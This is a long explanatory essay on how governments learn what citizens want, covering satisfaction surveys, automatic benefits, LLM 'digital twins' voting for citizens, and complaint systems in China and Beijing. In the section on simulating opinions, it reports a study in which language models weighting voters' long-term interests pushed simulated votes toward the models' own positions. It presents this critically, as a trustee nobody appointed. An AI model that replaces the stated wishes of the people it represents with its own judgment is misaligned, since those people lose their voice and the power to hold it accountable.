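Surveys can be specific enough to suggest a remedy. CDC learned that people who had worked with the same project officer for at least three years rated their partnership with the agency eight points higher than those who had worked with theirs for less than a year. About a third of respondents disliked its online monitoring platforms. The resulting recommendations included reducing staff turnover and using fewer software platforms, which the agency can do without an election.

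Satisfaction scores also include the views of people who don't or can't vote. About a third of eligible Americans don't vote even in presidential elections, and foreign residents generally can't. In Dubai, where most residents are foreigners, a survey may be one of the few ways an ordinary person can tell the government anything. Abolishing the survey because it isn't a ballot would leave that person with less influence.

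People outside the agency can use the results too. In 2026 the ACSI score for complaint handling fell by 7% to 65 while the number of complaints stayed flat, which ACSI took as a sign that agencies had less capacity to resolve them. Roughly 385,000 federal employees had left. A congressional committee could ask department heads to explain the fall. The scores are more useful for this because ACSI is not part of the government whose services it measures.

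Officials can reasonably use satisfaction scores to decide which form to rewrite, where to put more staff, or which office to inspect first, but not to decide who should qualify for a benefit. They will learn more by comparing an office with its own past results than with offices that provide different services. They should hesitate before tying anyone's pay to the scores, and they should publish the number of people turned away alongside them.

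## Can government act on what it infers people want instead of what they ask for?

In a satisfaction survey, a government at least asks people a question. With enough data, it could try to work out the answer without asking. A want it attributes to someone in this way is an inferred preference, whereas a voiced demand is something the person has chosen to ask for by voting, complaining, petitioning or protesting.

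Some governments already predict who qualifies for a benefit and pay it before anyone applies. They also infer what people want from their behaviour, such as which buses they catch. Researchers have built models that predict how a particular person would vote on a policy. The evidence behind these practices varies widely, and an argument that justifies paying a benefit automatically may not justify letting software vote.

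### Services that arrive without an application

After parents in Estonia register a birth, the state's computers check which family benefits they qualify for, and the parents only have to confirm the offer and their details. Since 2015, Austria has paid its family allowance after many births without an application. Hendrik Scholta and colleagues named this idea the "no-stop shop" in *From One-Stop Shop to No-Stop Shop* (2019). Citizens do nothing at a no-stop shop because the government acts on data it already has, whereas a one-stop shop puts every service in one place but still requires them to fill in a form.

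These governments infer very little about what people want. A legislature has already decided that parents of newborns should get the money, and almost everyone who qualifies will want it. The software only has to predict whether a family qualifies, which officials can check against records. It can still make mistakes, for example when a register lacks a child born abroad. If parents usually hear from the state when they qualify, they may take silence to mean that they don't, and they have no refusal letter to appeal against.

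The consultancy Accenture and the World Governments Summit, which holds an annual conference in Dubai, set out a more ambitious ideal in *Getting to the Five-Star Review* (2026). An Accenture executive said that the best services arrive "before residents even need to ask" (WAM, 2026). The report draws on a study of 7,250 residents and 4,100 frontline government employees. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Singapore consistently lead its index of proactivity.

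Accenture sells this kind of work to governments, so its report is better evidence of what consultants recommend than of what residents want. It treats removing "friction" from people's lives as the test of an excellent government. Much friction is pointless, such as having to upload a tenancy contract that another office already holds, but an application form is also where many people first read a rule and find out they disagree with it. Only 47% of residents trusted their government to use AI responsibly, and the report recommends public registers of algorithms. A register would help people find out how a department predicts their needs, but somebody would still have to question the department.

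### Reading wants from behaviour

In 2012 Boston introduced Street Bump, an app that used a phone's motion sensors to detect potholes while its owner drove, so nobody had to report them. An app like this might have found nearly all the potholes in the earlier example of two neighbourhoods that reported theirs unequally. But it could find only the potholes that smartphone owners drove over, and poorer and older people were less likely to own a smartphone. Boston reduced this problem by giving the app first to its own road inspectors, who cover the whole city.

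Almost everyone wants the city to fix potholes, but other wants are harder to infer. Behaviour can reveal only what people prefer among the options they have. Suppose travel-card data show only 12 passengers on the last bus, which leaves at 11 pm, and the council concludes that few people want late buses. Sixty hospital workers finish at 11.30 and pay for taxis. They would like a bus at 11.45, but the data don't show this because there has never been one.

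It also reveals more about what people want for themselves than about what they want for their town. Someone who drives to work every day may still vote for bus lanes.

A government that predicts behaviour well may be tempted to change it. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, warn that predictable behaviour is easier to control, including by manipulation. If the council learned which message made each group of passengers accept a service cut, it could use those messages to make passengers' wants fit the timetable.

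### Simulating a citizen's opinions

The physicist César Hidalgo proposed in a 2018 talk that every citizen could have a software agent that learns her views and votes on laws for her, an idea known as augmented democracy. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, places it between representative democracy, in which people choose politicians, and direct democracy, in which they decide on policies themselves. A voter who likes a party's health policy but hates its tax policy has to take both or neither. She doesn't have time to study every bill, but her agent, or "digital twin", could vote on each one separately.

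Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested the idea with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Online, 267 volunteers had compared pairs of proposals drawn from 67 in the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro, making 8,719 choices in total. The researchers took six large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and trained them further on half the volunteers' choices and on details such as their age, sex, education, location and political views. They then gave the models the same kinds of details about the other half and had them predict those people's choices.

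The best model predicted volunteers' choices correctly about 77% of the time and three others about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models did better than a simple rule that people on the left choose Lula's proposals and people on the right choose Bolsonaro's. The predictions also helped estimate what the whole group wanted. The choices of a random 5% of volunteers accounted for only about 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were among all 267. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other volunteers raised this to about 75%.

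These agents were not close copies of individual people, though. In the test of individual choices, a model could not distinguish between two left-wing, 26-year-old men from Rio de Janeiro who both had master's degrees. Some models also changed their answers when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals. Gudiño and colleagues concluded that language models were not ready for a full system of augmented democracy.

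Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave models much more information about each person by interviewing more than 1,000 Americans for two hours each. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that the team scored each twin against the person's own consistency. If someone gives the same answer to 80% of questions two weeks later, and her twin matches 68% of her answers, the twin scores 68/80, or 0.85.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared people and twins on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. They measured closeness, so a twin that answers 6 where the person answered 5, on a scale from 1 to 7, scores 0.83. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used Dutch people's earlier survey answers to predict their exact answers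 to later questions. The three scales differ, so only the figures within a row are comparable:

| Experiment | With background details only | With personal history as well |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, general social questions | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Peng and colleagues | 0.746 | 0.748 |
| Jia and colleagues, most accurate model | 0.515 | 0.536 |

The interviews seem to have helped a lot. But Peng and colleagues note that the data are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. In their own studies, giving a twin hundreds of a person's answers brought its responses hardly any closer to that person's own. The extra answers did help the twins rank people, for example by who trusts others more, but the correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.20, where 1 would be perfect. Correlations were lower still on political questions. Several other models,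 including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not do much better.

Jia and colleagues used newer models, including GPT 5.4, but their twins still matched the person's own answer only about half the time. A model with no information about the person matched it 48% of the time. The twins were more useful for estimating how answers spread across the population, as in Brazil. On this evidence, a government might reasonably use simulated citizens to try out a questionnaire, but not to decide what any individual citizen wants.

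In the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins' answers were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm than those of the people they imitated. A government that used twins to gauge public opinion of its own use of AI might therefore overestimate support.

### Right 87% of the time

Suppose a model predicts the opinions of the 100,000 people in a town. It is right about 90% of the 90,000 people in the majority and 60% of the other 10,000.

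| | Majority | Minority | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Right predictions | 81,000 | 6,000 | 87,000 |
| Wrong predictions | 9,000 | 4,000 | 13,000 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% | 87% |

The council could truthfully announce that its model is 87% accurate. But for the minority, the model is only slightly better than a coin flip, which would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question. The minority makes up a tenth of the town but bears nearly a third of the mistakes. The overall figure also gives the council little reason to fix this, because it would still be 87% if accuracy rose to 92% for the majority and fell to 42% for the minority.

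The direction of the mistakes also matters. Suppose 7,000 people in the minority want to keep their clinic open and 3,000 don't. If all 4,000 mistakes are about people who want it open, the model's count is 3,000 for the clinic and 7,000 against.

In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had two language models use survey profiles to predict how thousands of Americans voted in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. The models predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly, but their estimates of some groups' vote shares were off by 10 percentage points or more.

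Some attempts to reduce these errors made them worse. Leaving gender out of the profiles reduced the largest error for either gender by 42% with one model and 22% with the other, perhaps because the models had exaggerated the difference between men and women. But leaving out race increased the average group error by over 40%. Instructing the models to be fair did not help, and could double the error for a group. Running a model repeatedly and taking its most common answer did not help either, because a mistake it makes every time is also its most common answer.

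Studies disagree about whose views the models predict least accurately. In Brazil, the models were more accurate for liberals and for people with a college education. Peng and colleagues found their twins more accurate for people who were richer, better educated or politically moderate. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) reports that accuracy was highest for moderates and fell towards both political extremes, with no clear difference between men and women. Jia and colleagues found little difference by gender, age or type of household, but their twins did worst for people with unusual patterns of answers. But *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) cites Park's interviews as evidence that richer personal information reduces bias between groups. The people most at risk of being misjudged are probably those whose views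 don't fit their description, and comparing accuracy by age and sex would not identify them.

All these researchers tried to predict what people would say. A government could instead have a model judge what is good for them. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches using 100 invented American voters. When the models predicted votes, 59% of the voters supported more immigration. When the models gave heavy weight to each voter's long-term interests, support rose to 92%, much closer to the models' own default position. Votes also moved towards expert opinion on questions where experts largely agree, such as limiting carbon emissions, so the change isn't always for the worse. But Republican and low-income profiles moved the most. For a real voter, the model would also be acting as a trustee, in Waldron's sense, whom she had not appointed.

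### The case for inference

Demands are also a biased guide to what people want. In *The Unheavenly Chorus* (2012), Kay Schlozman, Sidney Verba and Henry Brady showed that the demands American politicians hear come disproportionately from affluent and well-educated people. Making a demand takes time, confidence and often a good command of the official language. A parent with two jobs may never claim a benefit, let alone write to her MP about it. If the state pays her automatically, she doesn't have to do anything, and her share no longer depends on how forcefully she can demand it.

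Some researchers hope to do the same for people who don't vote. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) describes more than 50,000 simulated voters who stood in for absent ones in 363 scenarios, from national elections to votes on local budgets. *Generative AI voting* (2024) reports that simulated voters can bring results closer to those of a full turnout, even though the models were poor at predicting individual preferences in complex votes. The paper treats people who abstain on purpose separately, since they may not want a stand-in. This exception is important but hard to apply, because officials cannot easily tell from a list of non-voters who was protesting and who was busy.

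The argument is very strong for benefits, fairly strong for potholes, and weaker for opinions. If twins are least accurate for poorer and less educated people, as some of the studies suggest, they may repeat the bias they were supposed to correct. A government that wants to hear from quiet people can also ask a random sample of them. A survey of 1,000 residents costs money, but no resident has to take the initiative, and the answers come from the residents themselves.

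### What people do when they ask

Suppose a council has to save money and uses a digital twin of each resident to predict whether that person would rather close the library or the swimming pool. Most of the predictions favour closing the pool, and we can assume that all the predictions are correct.

A woman who swims there might have told a public meeting that it is the only exercise her disabled mother can take. Some library users might then have changed their minds, and the council would have had an argument to respond to as well as a number. She might also have rejected the question and asked why the council was closing either of them while it paid for new offices. A twin that can only choose between two options cannot do this. The Brazilian volunteers were similarly limited, since they could choose only among proposals that two candidates had already made.

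If she signs a petition to save the pool, she commits herself publicly. Her neighbours can ask her to defend her position, the organisers can ask her to come to the next meeting, and a councillor may reasonably worry about her vote. She can also see who else has signed. If the council merely predicts that she wants the pool kept, no one has committed to anything, and a council that dislikes the prediction can adjust the model. If only the council holds the predictions, the pool's supporters are as isolated as the drivers with epilepsy who complained separately.

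The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han think democracy consists mostly of this. They argue that people work out what they want politically as members of "publics", groups that compete, bargain and stay together over time. One of their examples is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes churches, Islamic centres and Black barbershops. After the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, some members were furious and others approved. They held difficult discussions and stayed together, and the following year they helped win a large package of social legislation. Accurate twins would have shown that the members disagreed about abortion, but could hardly have shown that the coalition would survive, because the members settled that by negotiating with one another.

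In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, Farrell draws on Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which describes a view that a representative body should work like a map, giving accurate information about the people it represents. Pitkin objected that such representation "entails neither authorization nor accountability". Farrell applies her point to small assemblies of randomly chosen citizens, but it applies at least as well to digital twins, because a council with more accurate information about public opinion could still ignore it.

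In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011), the political theorist Lisa Disch argued that people form many of their preferences in response to what politicians and campaigns say to them. If so, a government cannot simply infer what citizens want and then respond, because its own conduct helped to shape those preferences. Disch concluded that we should judge a political system partly by whether it encourages people to object to the claims others make on their behalf. The demands people voice can be influenced in the same way. A petition may reflect the views of a clever organiser more than those of its signatories, although other people can answer the organiser in public.

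In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) accept that AI agents might one day represent people's preferences more faithfully than politicians do, and they think the experiment is worth running. They still advise keeping language models out of formal democratic decisions. A voter who loses a majority vote can see how she lost, but if she loses to a count of predictions, she has good reason to suspect the model. People also don't develop the habits of citizenship by delegating politics to software. Existing systems also treat preferences as fixed and give people no chance to change their minds by talking to someone who disagrees.

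Some supporters of augmented democracy might reply that most people don't have these conversations, since an ordinary voter spends little time at public meetings and ISAIAH is unusual. This is a fair point against anyone who compares twins with an ideal public. But an ordinary voter, like the Norlander who never votes, can still act if she starts to care, and her twin's vote would be a poor substitute if the council had decided before she heard about the issue.

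### Would a right to correct the inference be enough?

Suppose the council had to show each resident what it has inferred about her and change anything she says is wrong. For benefits, this would solve much of the problem. A parent could add a child missing from the register, provided the state also told her when it decided she did not qualify. European data protection law already gives people a right to correct inaccurate personal data. But Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that the law gives people much less control over what others infer from that data.

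A right to correct predicted opinions would also help. Lazar and Manuali think that regular updates could fix the problem of static preferences. A resident who reads the vote predicted for her and changes it turns an inferred preference into a stated demand, with less effort than writing one from scratch.

But that effort would bring back some of the bias of voice. In the town where the model is 87% accurate, suppose half of the 9,000 mistakes about the majority get corrected, but only a tenth of the 4,000 about the minority, perhaps because its members have less time or trust the council less. That leaves 4,500 mistakes about the majority and 3,600 about the minority. Overall accuracy rises to about 92%, but the minority's share of the mistakes rises from 31% to 44%. The council would need to check a random sample of predictions in each group, whether or not anyone had complained.

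The right would also mean little if the model served as a trustee, because a resident could report that she opposes a policy and the council could reply that the model's output was based on her long-term interests.

To restore what people can do when they ask for something themselves, the council would have to let them do more than edit their own records. It could publish how many people had corrected each prediction, let them add reasons and new options, help them contact one another, and delay the decision until they had finished. The twins would then provide a first draft for a public consultation, which seems a much better use of them than casting votes.

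Even then, the woman who swims may have nothing to correct. Her twin correctly recorded that she wanted to keep the pool, and the council counted her preference but closed the pool anyway. She wants to know why the new offices were never on the list, and a right to correct her record does not oblige anyone to tell her.

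## Why do Chinese officials answer citizens who cannot vote them out?

Higher authorities appoint China's mayors, and residents cannot vote them out. People still write to them about missing benefits, broken street lights and cold flats, and many get an answer. Political scientists call this kind of rule responsive authoritarianism. Heurlin's *Responsive Authoritarianism in China* defines a responsive authoritarian regime as one that actively monitors opposition to its policies and changes some of them when the opposition seems especially widespread. Robert Weller, James Reilly and Daniela Stockmann had used the term before Heurlin.

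Heurlin's main example is the loss of land and homes to development. In 1997 a shopkeeper facing eviction told a reporter that people who protested went to jail while others got the best apartments. By the early 2000s local governments often paid protesters to keep quiet, and the central government later required market-rate compensation for homeowners whose houses were demolished. Heurlin thinks such concessions are meant to strengthen the state and prevent a revolutionary opposition from forming.

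### What rulers learn from complaints

Rulers who allow no free elections or free press have trouble finding out what is going wrong. Local officials have little reason to report their own failures, journalists may be unable to report them, and citizens who fear punishment keep their opinions to themselves. A citizen's letter about an unheated flat gives the government some of this information with almost no effort on its part.

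Distelhorst and Hou (2017), in *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule*, argue that people will keep telling the government about their problems only if writing tends to help them. Suppose a woman spends an hour on a letter asking for her heating to be fixed. She values the hour at 20 yuan and the repair at 100 yuan, so she will write if she thinks the chance of success is better than one in five. If the mayor's office helps only one person in ten, she will eventually stop writing, and the government will no longer hear about her building. On this theory, officials have a reason to answer even people who pose no threat.

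### Threatening a county government

Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, tested what makes county officials reply. They looked for official web forums in all 2,869 Chinese counties and could post a request in 2,103 counties. The response rates are from May 2014, according to China Data Lab's *Exploring Why Authoritarian Regimes Are Responsive to Ordinary Citizens*.

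The request came from an invented man who, like his wife, had lost his job. He had a sick mother and a son at school, and his residential committee had told him he did not qualify for Dibao, a cash benefit for poor households. He asked the county to help him get it. Some counties received only this request. In others, chosen at random, the man added that his neighbours had the same problem and would "figure out what we can do together", that he would have to report the matter to higher officials, or that he was a long-standing and loyal member of the Communist Party.

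| What the man added | Counties that replied | Replied publicly | Gave direct information about Dibao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 21% | 18% |
| He and his neighbours might act together | 42% | 32% | 25% |
| He would tell higher officials | 40% | 26% | 23% |
| He was a loyal Party member | 36% | 25% | 18% |

Both threats clearly raised the reply rate, by about 10 and 8 percentage points. The difference between them could be due to chance, as could the 4-point effect of claiming loyalty. The first effect is surprisingly large, since most people who commented on the design expected that threat to do nothing because it was so vague.

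The man's threat to act with his neighbours also made counties more likely to reply publicly. Chen and colleagues suggest that a public reply reaches all the unhappy neighbours at once, whereas an official who fears a complaint to his superiors would rather settle the matter privately. This explanation is plausible, but they did not predict the pattern before seeing the data.

Even when the man threatened collective action, 58% of counties did not reply. The researchers counted almost any reply written by a person, including one that only told him he had left out his address. The man was fictitious, so this kind of experiment can measure whether officials write back and how useful their letters are, but not whether poor families get the money.

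### Do elected politicians reply more often?

In 2012 and 2013, Distelhorst and Hou sent 1,225 letters to the "Mayor's Mailbox", an online service for writing to city leaders. They wrote as unemployed people, a migrant worker, a recent graduate and an entrepreneur, asking about poverty relief, the minimum wage, business taxes or how to start a business. Mayors' offices gave a helpful answer to 43% of the letters.

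In similar studies of democracies, the response rate ranged from 14% for Brazilian candidates asked about their policy on unemployment to 78% for American election officials asked about voter identification. American state legislators answered 42% of questions about unemployment benefits, and Italian bureaucrats helped with 33% of requests.

These comparisons are rough. Questions about a politician's own views tend to get fewer replies than requests for help. A Chinese mayor's office can also call on a large bureaucracy, while an American state legislator may have only a small staff, but the Chinese offices serve far more people, nearly four million each on average.

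Marginal Revolution's *Street-Level Responsiveness of City Governments in China, Germany, and the United States* (2021) quotes the summary of a fairer test, in which researchers sent over 6,000 mayors' offices the same request for information on how to start a business. Chinese and German cities answered 36–37% of requests and American cities 22%. Chinese cities answered men more often than women but treated citizens and foreigners alike, while American and German cities favoured citizens.

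Elections seem unnecessary for getting routine questions answered, and may not even help much. Voters can remove an American mayor, but hardly any will base their vote on whether his staff answered an email about business permits. They have other things to judge him on, including his policies. These experiments did not compare how well Chinese and American policies match what people want.

### Complaints on a national message board

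Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *How institutionalized feedback works*, collected 238,835 messages that citizens sent to city-level Party secretaries in 2020 and 2021 through a national website, the Local Leader Message Board. Officials replied to 97.6% of them, so the researchers looked at the quality of the replies. About 71% of the replies were concrete, meaning they gave specific information or described some action, and 15% indicated that the problem had been resolved.

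People had to label each message as a complaint, a question, a suggestion, a request for help or an expression of thanks. Complaints got better replies than the other kinds, even after the researchers adjusted for things like topic, length and city. Their estimate implies that if an ordinary message had a 70% chance of a concrete reply, a similar complaint would have about a 77% chance.

The researchers checked whether complaints did better only because thank-you notes require no action. They read a random sample of 1,000 messages to see which ones asked for information or action, and found that complaints still did better. But they did not assign the complaints at random, so other differences between the messages may explain part of the gap.

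Wang and colleagues also collected 793,119 posts from a local website in Wuhan but analysed only those from 2019, to avoid the effects of the pandemic. Complaints there were again more likely to get concrete replies, but by a smaller margin, and were no more likely to be resolved. The researchers suggest that low-level offices may lack the money or authority to deal with harder problems.

A complaint also counts as "resolved" if the official's reply says it was. The researchers expect officials to lie rarely, because citizens can complain again and deceiving the central authorities in writing is risky. Chen and colleagues cite a 2013 survey of 29 provincial capitals in which 55% of people who had made a complaint or suggestion said the government had helped to resolve their problem. That is more encouraging than 15%, but helping with a problem is a lower standard than solving it.

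### Which explanation fits best?

Fear of unrest partly explains why officials reply. Counties replied more often to a man who hinted at collective action, and Distelhorst and Hou found that mayors' offices were more helpful in cities with more labour protests. But this fear cannot easily explain why those offices answered 45% of letters from a graduate who wanted to start a business, about the same share as from a migrant worker asking about the minimum wage. Distelhorst and Hou think their information theory explains this better, although they accept that officials in cities with more unrest may become more careful with everyone.

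Accountability to superiors probably explains more. In the sanctioning model, a citizen who threatens to tell higher officials raises the chance that someone with power over the county's leaders will notice neglect. The near-universal reply rate on the national message board is consistent with this, since the central authorities run the board and local governments have little influence over it. But the board also differs from the county forums in other ways, and its data are several years newer.

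Officials may fear unrest largely because they fear their superiors. Hu, Gong and Zhao (2025) note in *Mechanical Responsiveness* that officials who fail to defuse disputes can suffer severe career consequences. A county leader might therefore answer the man with angry neighbours because whoever decides on his promotion would hear about a protest. He might also answer because a protest would disrupt his work or interfere with his corruption. Chen and colleagues could not separate these motives, because the same threat would affect all of them.

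Career incentives can work through rewards as well as punishments. Distelhorst and Hou describe a system that rewards mayors for exceptional economic growth but rarely punishes poor performance. An ambitious mayor may be glad to hear from someone who wants to start a business, and may not care whether that person is Chinese or foreign. Ambition gives him much less reason to help an unemployed man apply for welfare.

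None of these studies tested whether professional duty leads officials to reply. The 32% of counties that replied without any threat may have employed conscientious staff who thought that a man in trouble deserved an answer. But superiors also evaluated those staff on how quickly and thoroughly they handled requests, so the staff faced pressure from above even when the letter contained no threat. To measure the effect of duty, researchers would need to find similar offices where nobody checked whether staff replied.

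Wang and colleagues could explain only a little of why complaints got better replies. Negative language accounted for 6.7% of the difference. Two signs of risk, words associated with protest and mentions of an earlier complaint to a government hotline, accounted for between 1.4% and 3.3%. I think pressure from superiors is the best single explanation for why officials reply at all, but other motives may also matter a lot.

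### Demands that officials do not answer

In the experiments, people asked how existing rules applied to them. The unemployed man wanted Dibao, and one county replied that a rural household could apply if it earned less than 2,400 yuan a year. We don't know how many counties would have replied if he had argued that the limit was too low. He would then have been in the same position as the foreign family in Abu Dhabi that wants a different limit on parking permits.

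Some evidence suggests that demands to change the rules are less likely to succeed. The Wilson Center's *Listening and Learning* describes a system that normally isolates policymakers from people who campaign for particular policies, with public comment on draft laws as a partial exception. But Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that attention to online complaints brings local policy closer to what the public wants, and Heurlin's account of land compensation shows that the central government sometimes changes a rule after widespread protest. The government still chooses which rules to reconsider, and Heurlin notes that it introduced no comparable measures for community and substitute teachers seeking benefits.

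Even very large organised protests can fail. Heurlin recounts Andrew Mertha's research on the Pubugou dam, where tens of thousands of farmers who had lost their land protested against low compensation. Mertha concluded that the protests had no effect on the project. In his wider study of dams, campaigners and journalists had more success when they presented the issue as protecting nature and culture.

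The government may also stop people from organising. Chen and colleagues cite work by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, who found that Chinese censors concentrate on posts about collective action under way and leave up much criticism of the government. So the unemployed man could get a reply by hinting that he might act with his neighbours, but if they had begun a protest, censors might delete a post about it.

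More recent reforms appear to favour people who write alone. Wilson Center's *Evaluating the Impact of Xi's "Responsive Government" Reforms on Policy Deliberation* reports that under Xi Jinping the government has tried to gather information from isolated individuals instead of through community-based channels. These individuals are in much the same position as the British drivers with epilepsy who complained separately.

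The evidence on openly political demands is weaker, because none of these experiments included one. Fewer than 5% of the county forums displayed a new post before officials had reviewed it. When Distelhorst and Hou read 100 letters that city governments had published, 76 were about public services and policies and only four reported corruption. Three of those four concerned a village election that the writers said was unfair, so political complaints sometimes appear. But officials had probably screened the letters, and nobody outside the government can tell how many others it received.

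### Could the replies stop?

These studies show that officials can answer many requests even where citizens are not free to oppose the government, at least while the officials' superiors want them to. The studies do not refute Dahl's assumption about lasting responsiveness, because they do not show that policy keeps matching what people want over several decades.

Pressure from above can also produce replies that help no one. Hu and colleagues analysed 861 online petitions in one district of a large Chinese city and interviewed local officials and petitioners. They found that officials answer to satisfy their superiors and avoid punishment, sometimes without resolving the dispute, and they call this "mechanical responsiveness". The office that receives the petition often has no power to decide the matter. Hu and colleagues warn that citizens may lose faith in the system and give up on it,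 an outcome that Distelhorst and Hou expect rulers to want to avoid.

Wang and colleagues point out that better digital surveillance may weaken the government's motive to respond, since officials would depend less on what people choose to report. If the authorities could already tell that a building was cold and its residents were angry, they would have less reason to fix the heating to keep residents writing to them.

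## How do China's complaint hotlines and online petitions work, and whom do they serve?

The experiments on Chinese local governments mostly measured whether an official wrote back. Beijing's 12345 hotline also records whether the official did anything. According to Xinhua's *Hotline service a "Chinese solution" for Beijing's urban governance*, the city merged more than 60 hotlines into it. One operator told Xinhua that few people had used the older hotlines because "the problem usually didn't get solved". In January 2019 Beijing began a reform called Jiesu Jiban, or "swift response to public complaints", under which hotline staff phone people back to ask how officials handled their problem. The answers can affect those officials' careers.

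### One complaint, from call to call-back

Habich-Sobiegalla, Zheng and Pluemmer, in *Temporal governance and accountability costs of Beijing’s digital citizen request system*, reconstructed one complaint from screenshots of the hotline's software. They changed the names, dates and times but kept the intervals between events. In their account, a Mr Wang phoned at 10.02 one morning to report rubbish at a factory gate.

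1. The operator chose a category for the complaint, summarised it and tagged its importance. The software then displayed the relevant waste regulations.
2. The complaint went to the district and from there to the town. It reached the town's screens at 10.07, and staff accepted it at 10.11.
3. The next day town officials inspected the site. People from the village cleared the rubbish and began checking the spot more often.
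4. Mr Wang got a phone call about the result. In the recording he says he is satisfied after 1 minute 36 seconds, and very satisfied five seconds later.
5. A hotline worker checked the recording and the town's report. Another then phoned Mr Wang and read out three questions: had the department contacted him, had it solved the problem, and how satisfied was he?

Officials have seven days to deal with most requests and 24 hours for failures of water, electricity, gas or heating. Complicated cases can take up to 30 days. If the hotline classes a request as "sudden, collective, and extreme", the police and the local Party committee must send people to the scene and report within two hours.

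### The three rates

The questions in the last call match the three rates on which Beijing judges its officials: response, resolution and satisfaction. Every month the city's Party secretary names the ten best and ten worst of its 343 streets and towns, the lowest level of formal government. The scores of these streets and towns often differ by only a fraction of a point. One street's Party secretary had to explain a low ranking to district leaders in six separate interviews in one week.

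City leaders can change how much each rate counts. During the pandemic, a timely response made up 40% of the score for pandemic-related requests, resolution 40% and satisfaction 20%. For everyday requests, a timely response counted for 20%. An office that responds to everything on time, solves half the problems and satisfies a quarter of the callers would score 65 out of 100 with the pandemic weights. It would score 50 with the everyday weights, if resolution and satisfaction count equally.

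The city's own figures show a huge improvement:

| | Early in the reform | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in the year | – | 24.2 million | 25.8 million |
| Resolution rate | 53% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Satisfaction rate | 65% | 97.0% | 97.7% |

The Online News Center of Beijing Forum on SRPC (2024) gives the earliest rates in *'Swift Response to Public Complaints' promotes grassroots governance*, and the 2024 rates come from *'Annual Report' of Beijing's 12345 Citizen Service Hotline Released* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2025). The 2025 figures come from *北京 12345 市民服务热线 2025 年度数据分析报告* (北京市政务服务和数据管理局, 2026), the annual report of the city bureau that runs the hotline.

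The rates appear to rest largely on the call-backs, but the annual report gives no formula, so it is unclear which requests the bureau counts. In 2025 the hotline sent 9.4 million requests to an office, and operators answered the other 16.4 million directly. If the bureau calculates the resolution rate from all 25.8 million requests and counts every direct answer as a solved problem, then all of the roughly 700,000 failures are among the 9.4 million sent to an office. The resolution rate for those requests would be about 92.6%, which is still impressive but means almost three times as many failures per hundred cases as the headline figure suggests.

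Many of the requests are also not about the government. About 7.1 million in 2025 concerned online platforms, such as shops, ticket sellers and food delivery companies. Many of these companies are registered in Beijing, so their customers call from all over the country. Someone who gets a refund for a concert ticket has good reason to say she is satisfied, but her answer doesn't show that the city corrects its own mistakes.

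The rates also leave out people who never call, and problems that come back after the call-back.

### A technology for watching officials

In 2017 a Beijing resident phoned the hotline repeatedly for two weeks about a blocked storm drain. The urban management bureau and the local township each said the drain was the other's job, and nobody came until her story spread on social media. Li, Zeng and Liu argue in *From Buck-Passing to Rapid Response* (2026) that both offices were behaving rationally. An office that cleared the drain might have become responsible for it from then on, and the city's leaders had no easy way to find out who was neglecting what.

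Software now makes it harder for offices to pass a problem on. In June 2019 a resident reported an illegal multi-storey building going up in a narrow alley. Within minutes the system sent the case to the street office and two district bureaus, and put the street office in charge. The case counted towards the three rates of all three, so a bureau that delayed its paperwork would also lower its own score. At a district meeting in 2021, the researchers watched a street director show the live scores on a screen to the district's leaders. He told a bureau chief that his missing inspection report would soon put them on the city's "shame roll" of poor performers.

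Li and colleagues call the platform a "political technology", meaning a tool for solving a political problem, in this case that leaders cannot see what their subordinates are doing. Callers supply the missing information for free, and every call raises the chance that a superior will catch an official neglecting his work. According to municipal data that Li and colleagues cite, the average time to resolve a complaint fell from more than 20 days to fewer than 5 by the end of 2022. Among complaints that needed several agencies, the share they resolved jointly rose from 42% in 2017 to 78%.

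The researchers knew the system well, having interviewed 42 people, mostly officials, and spent more than 60 hours observing meetings and call centres. But they compared Beijing only with its own past, and their account of how the old system would have handled the illegal building is hypothetical. They do not say what happened to the building after the reformed system took up the case. The city government's website hosts their paper, and Li praised the reform at the city's forum in 2024, but they are frank about its faults. Their evidence that the system puts pressure on officials is convincing, though their evidence on how much better off residents are is weaker.

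Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues also had official ties. Their interviews were part of a project the city commissioned, and Zheng works at the Communist Party's Central Party School. They still reached more critical conclusions.

### Fitting a demand into 2,245 categories

Operators classify each complaint using a system with 2,245 categories at its most detailed level. Each category is assigned to particular departments, so the operator's choice largely determines who has to act. Operators can also tag a request with a political slogan, which lets the government count a repaired lamp as progress towards a Party goal.

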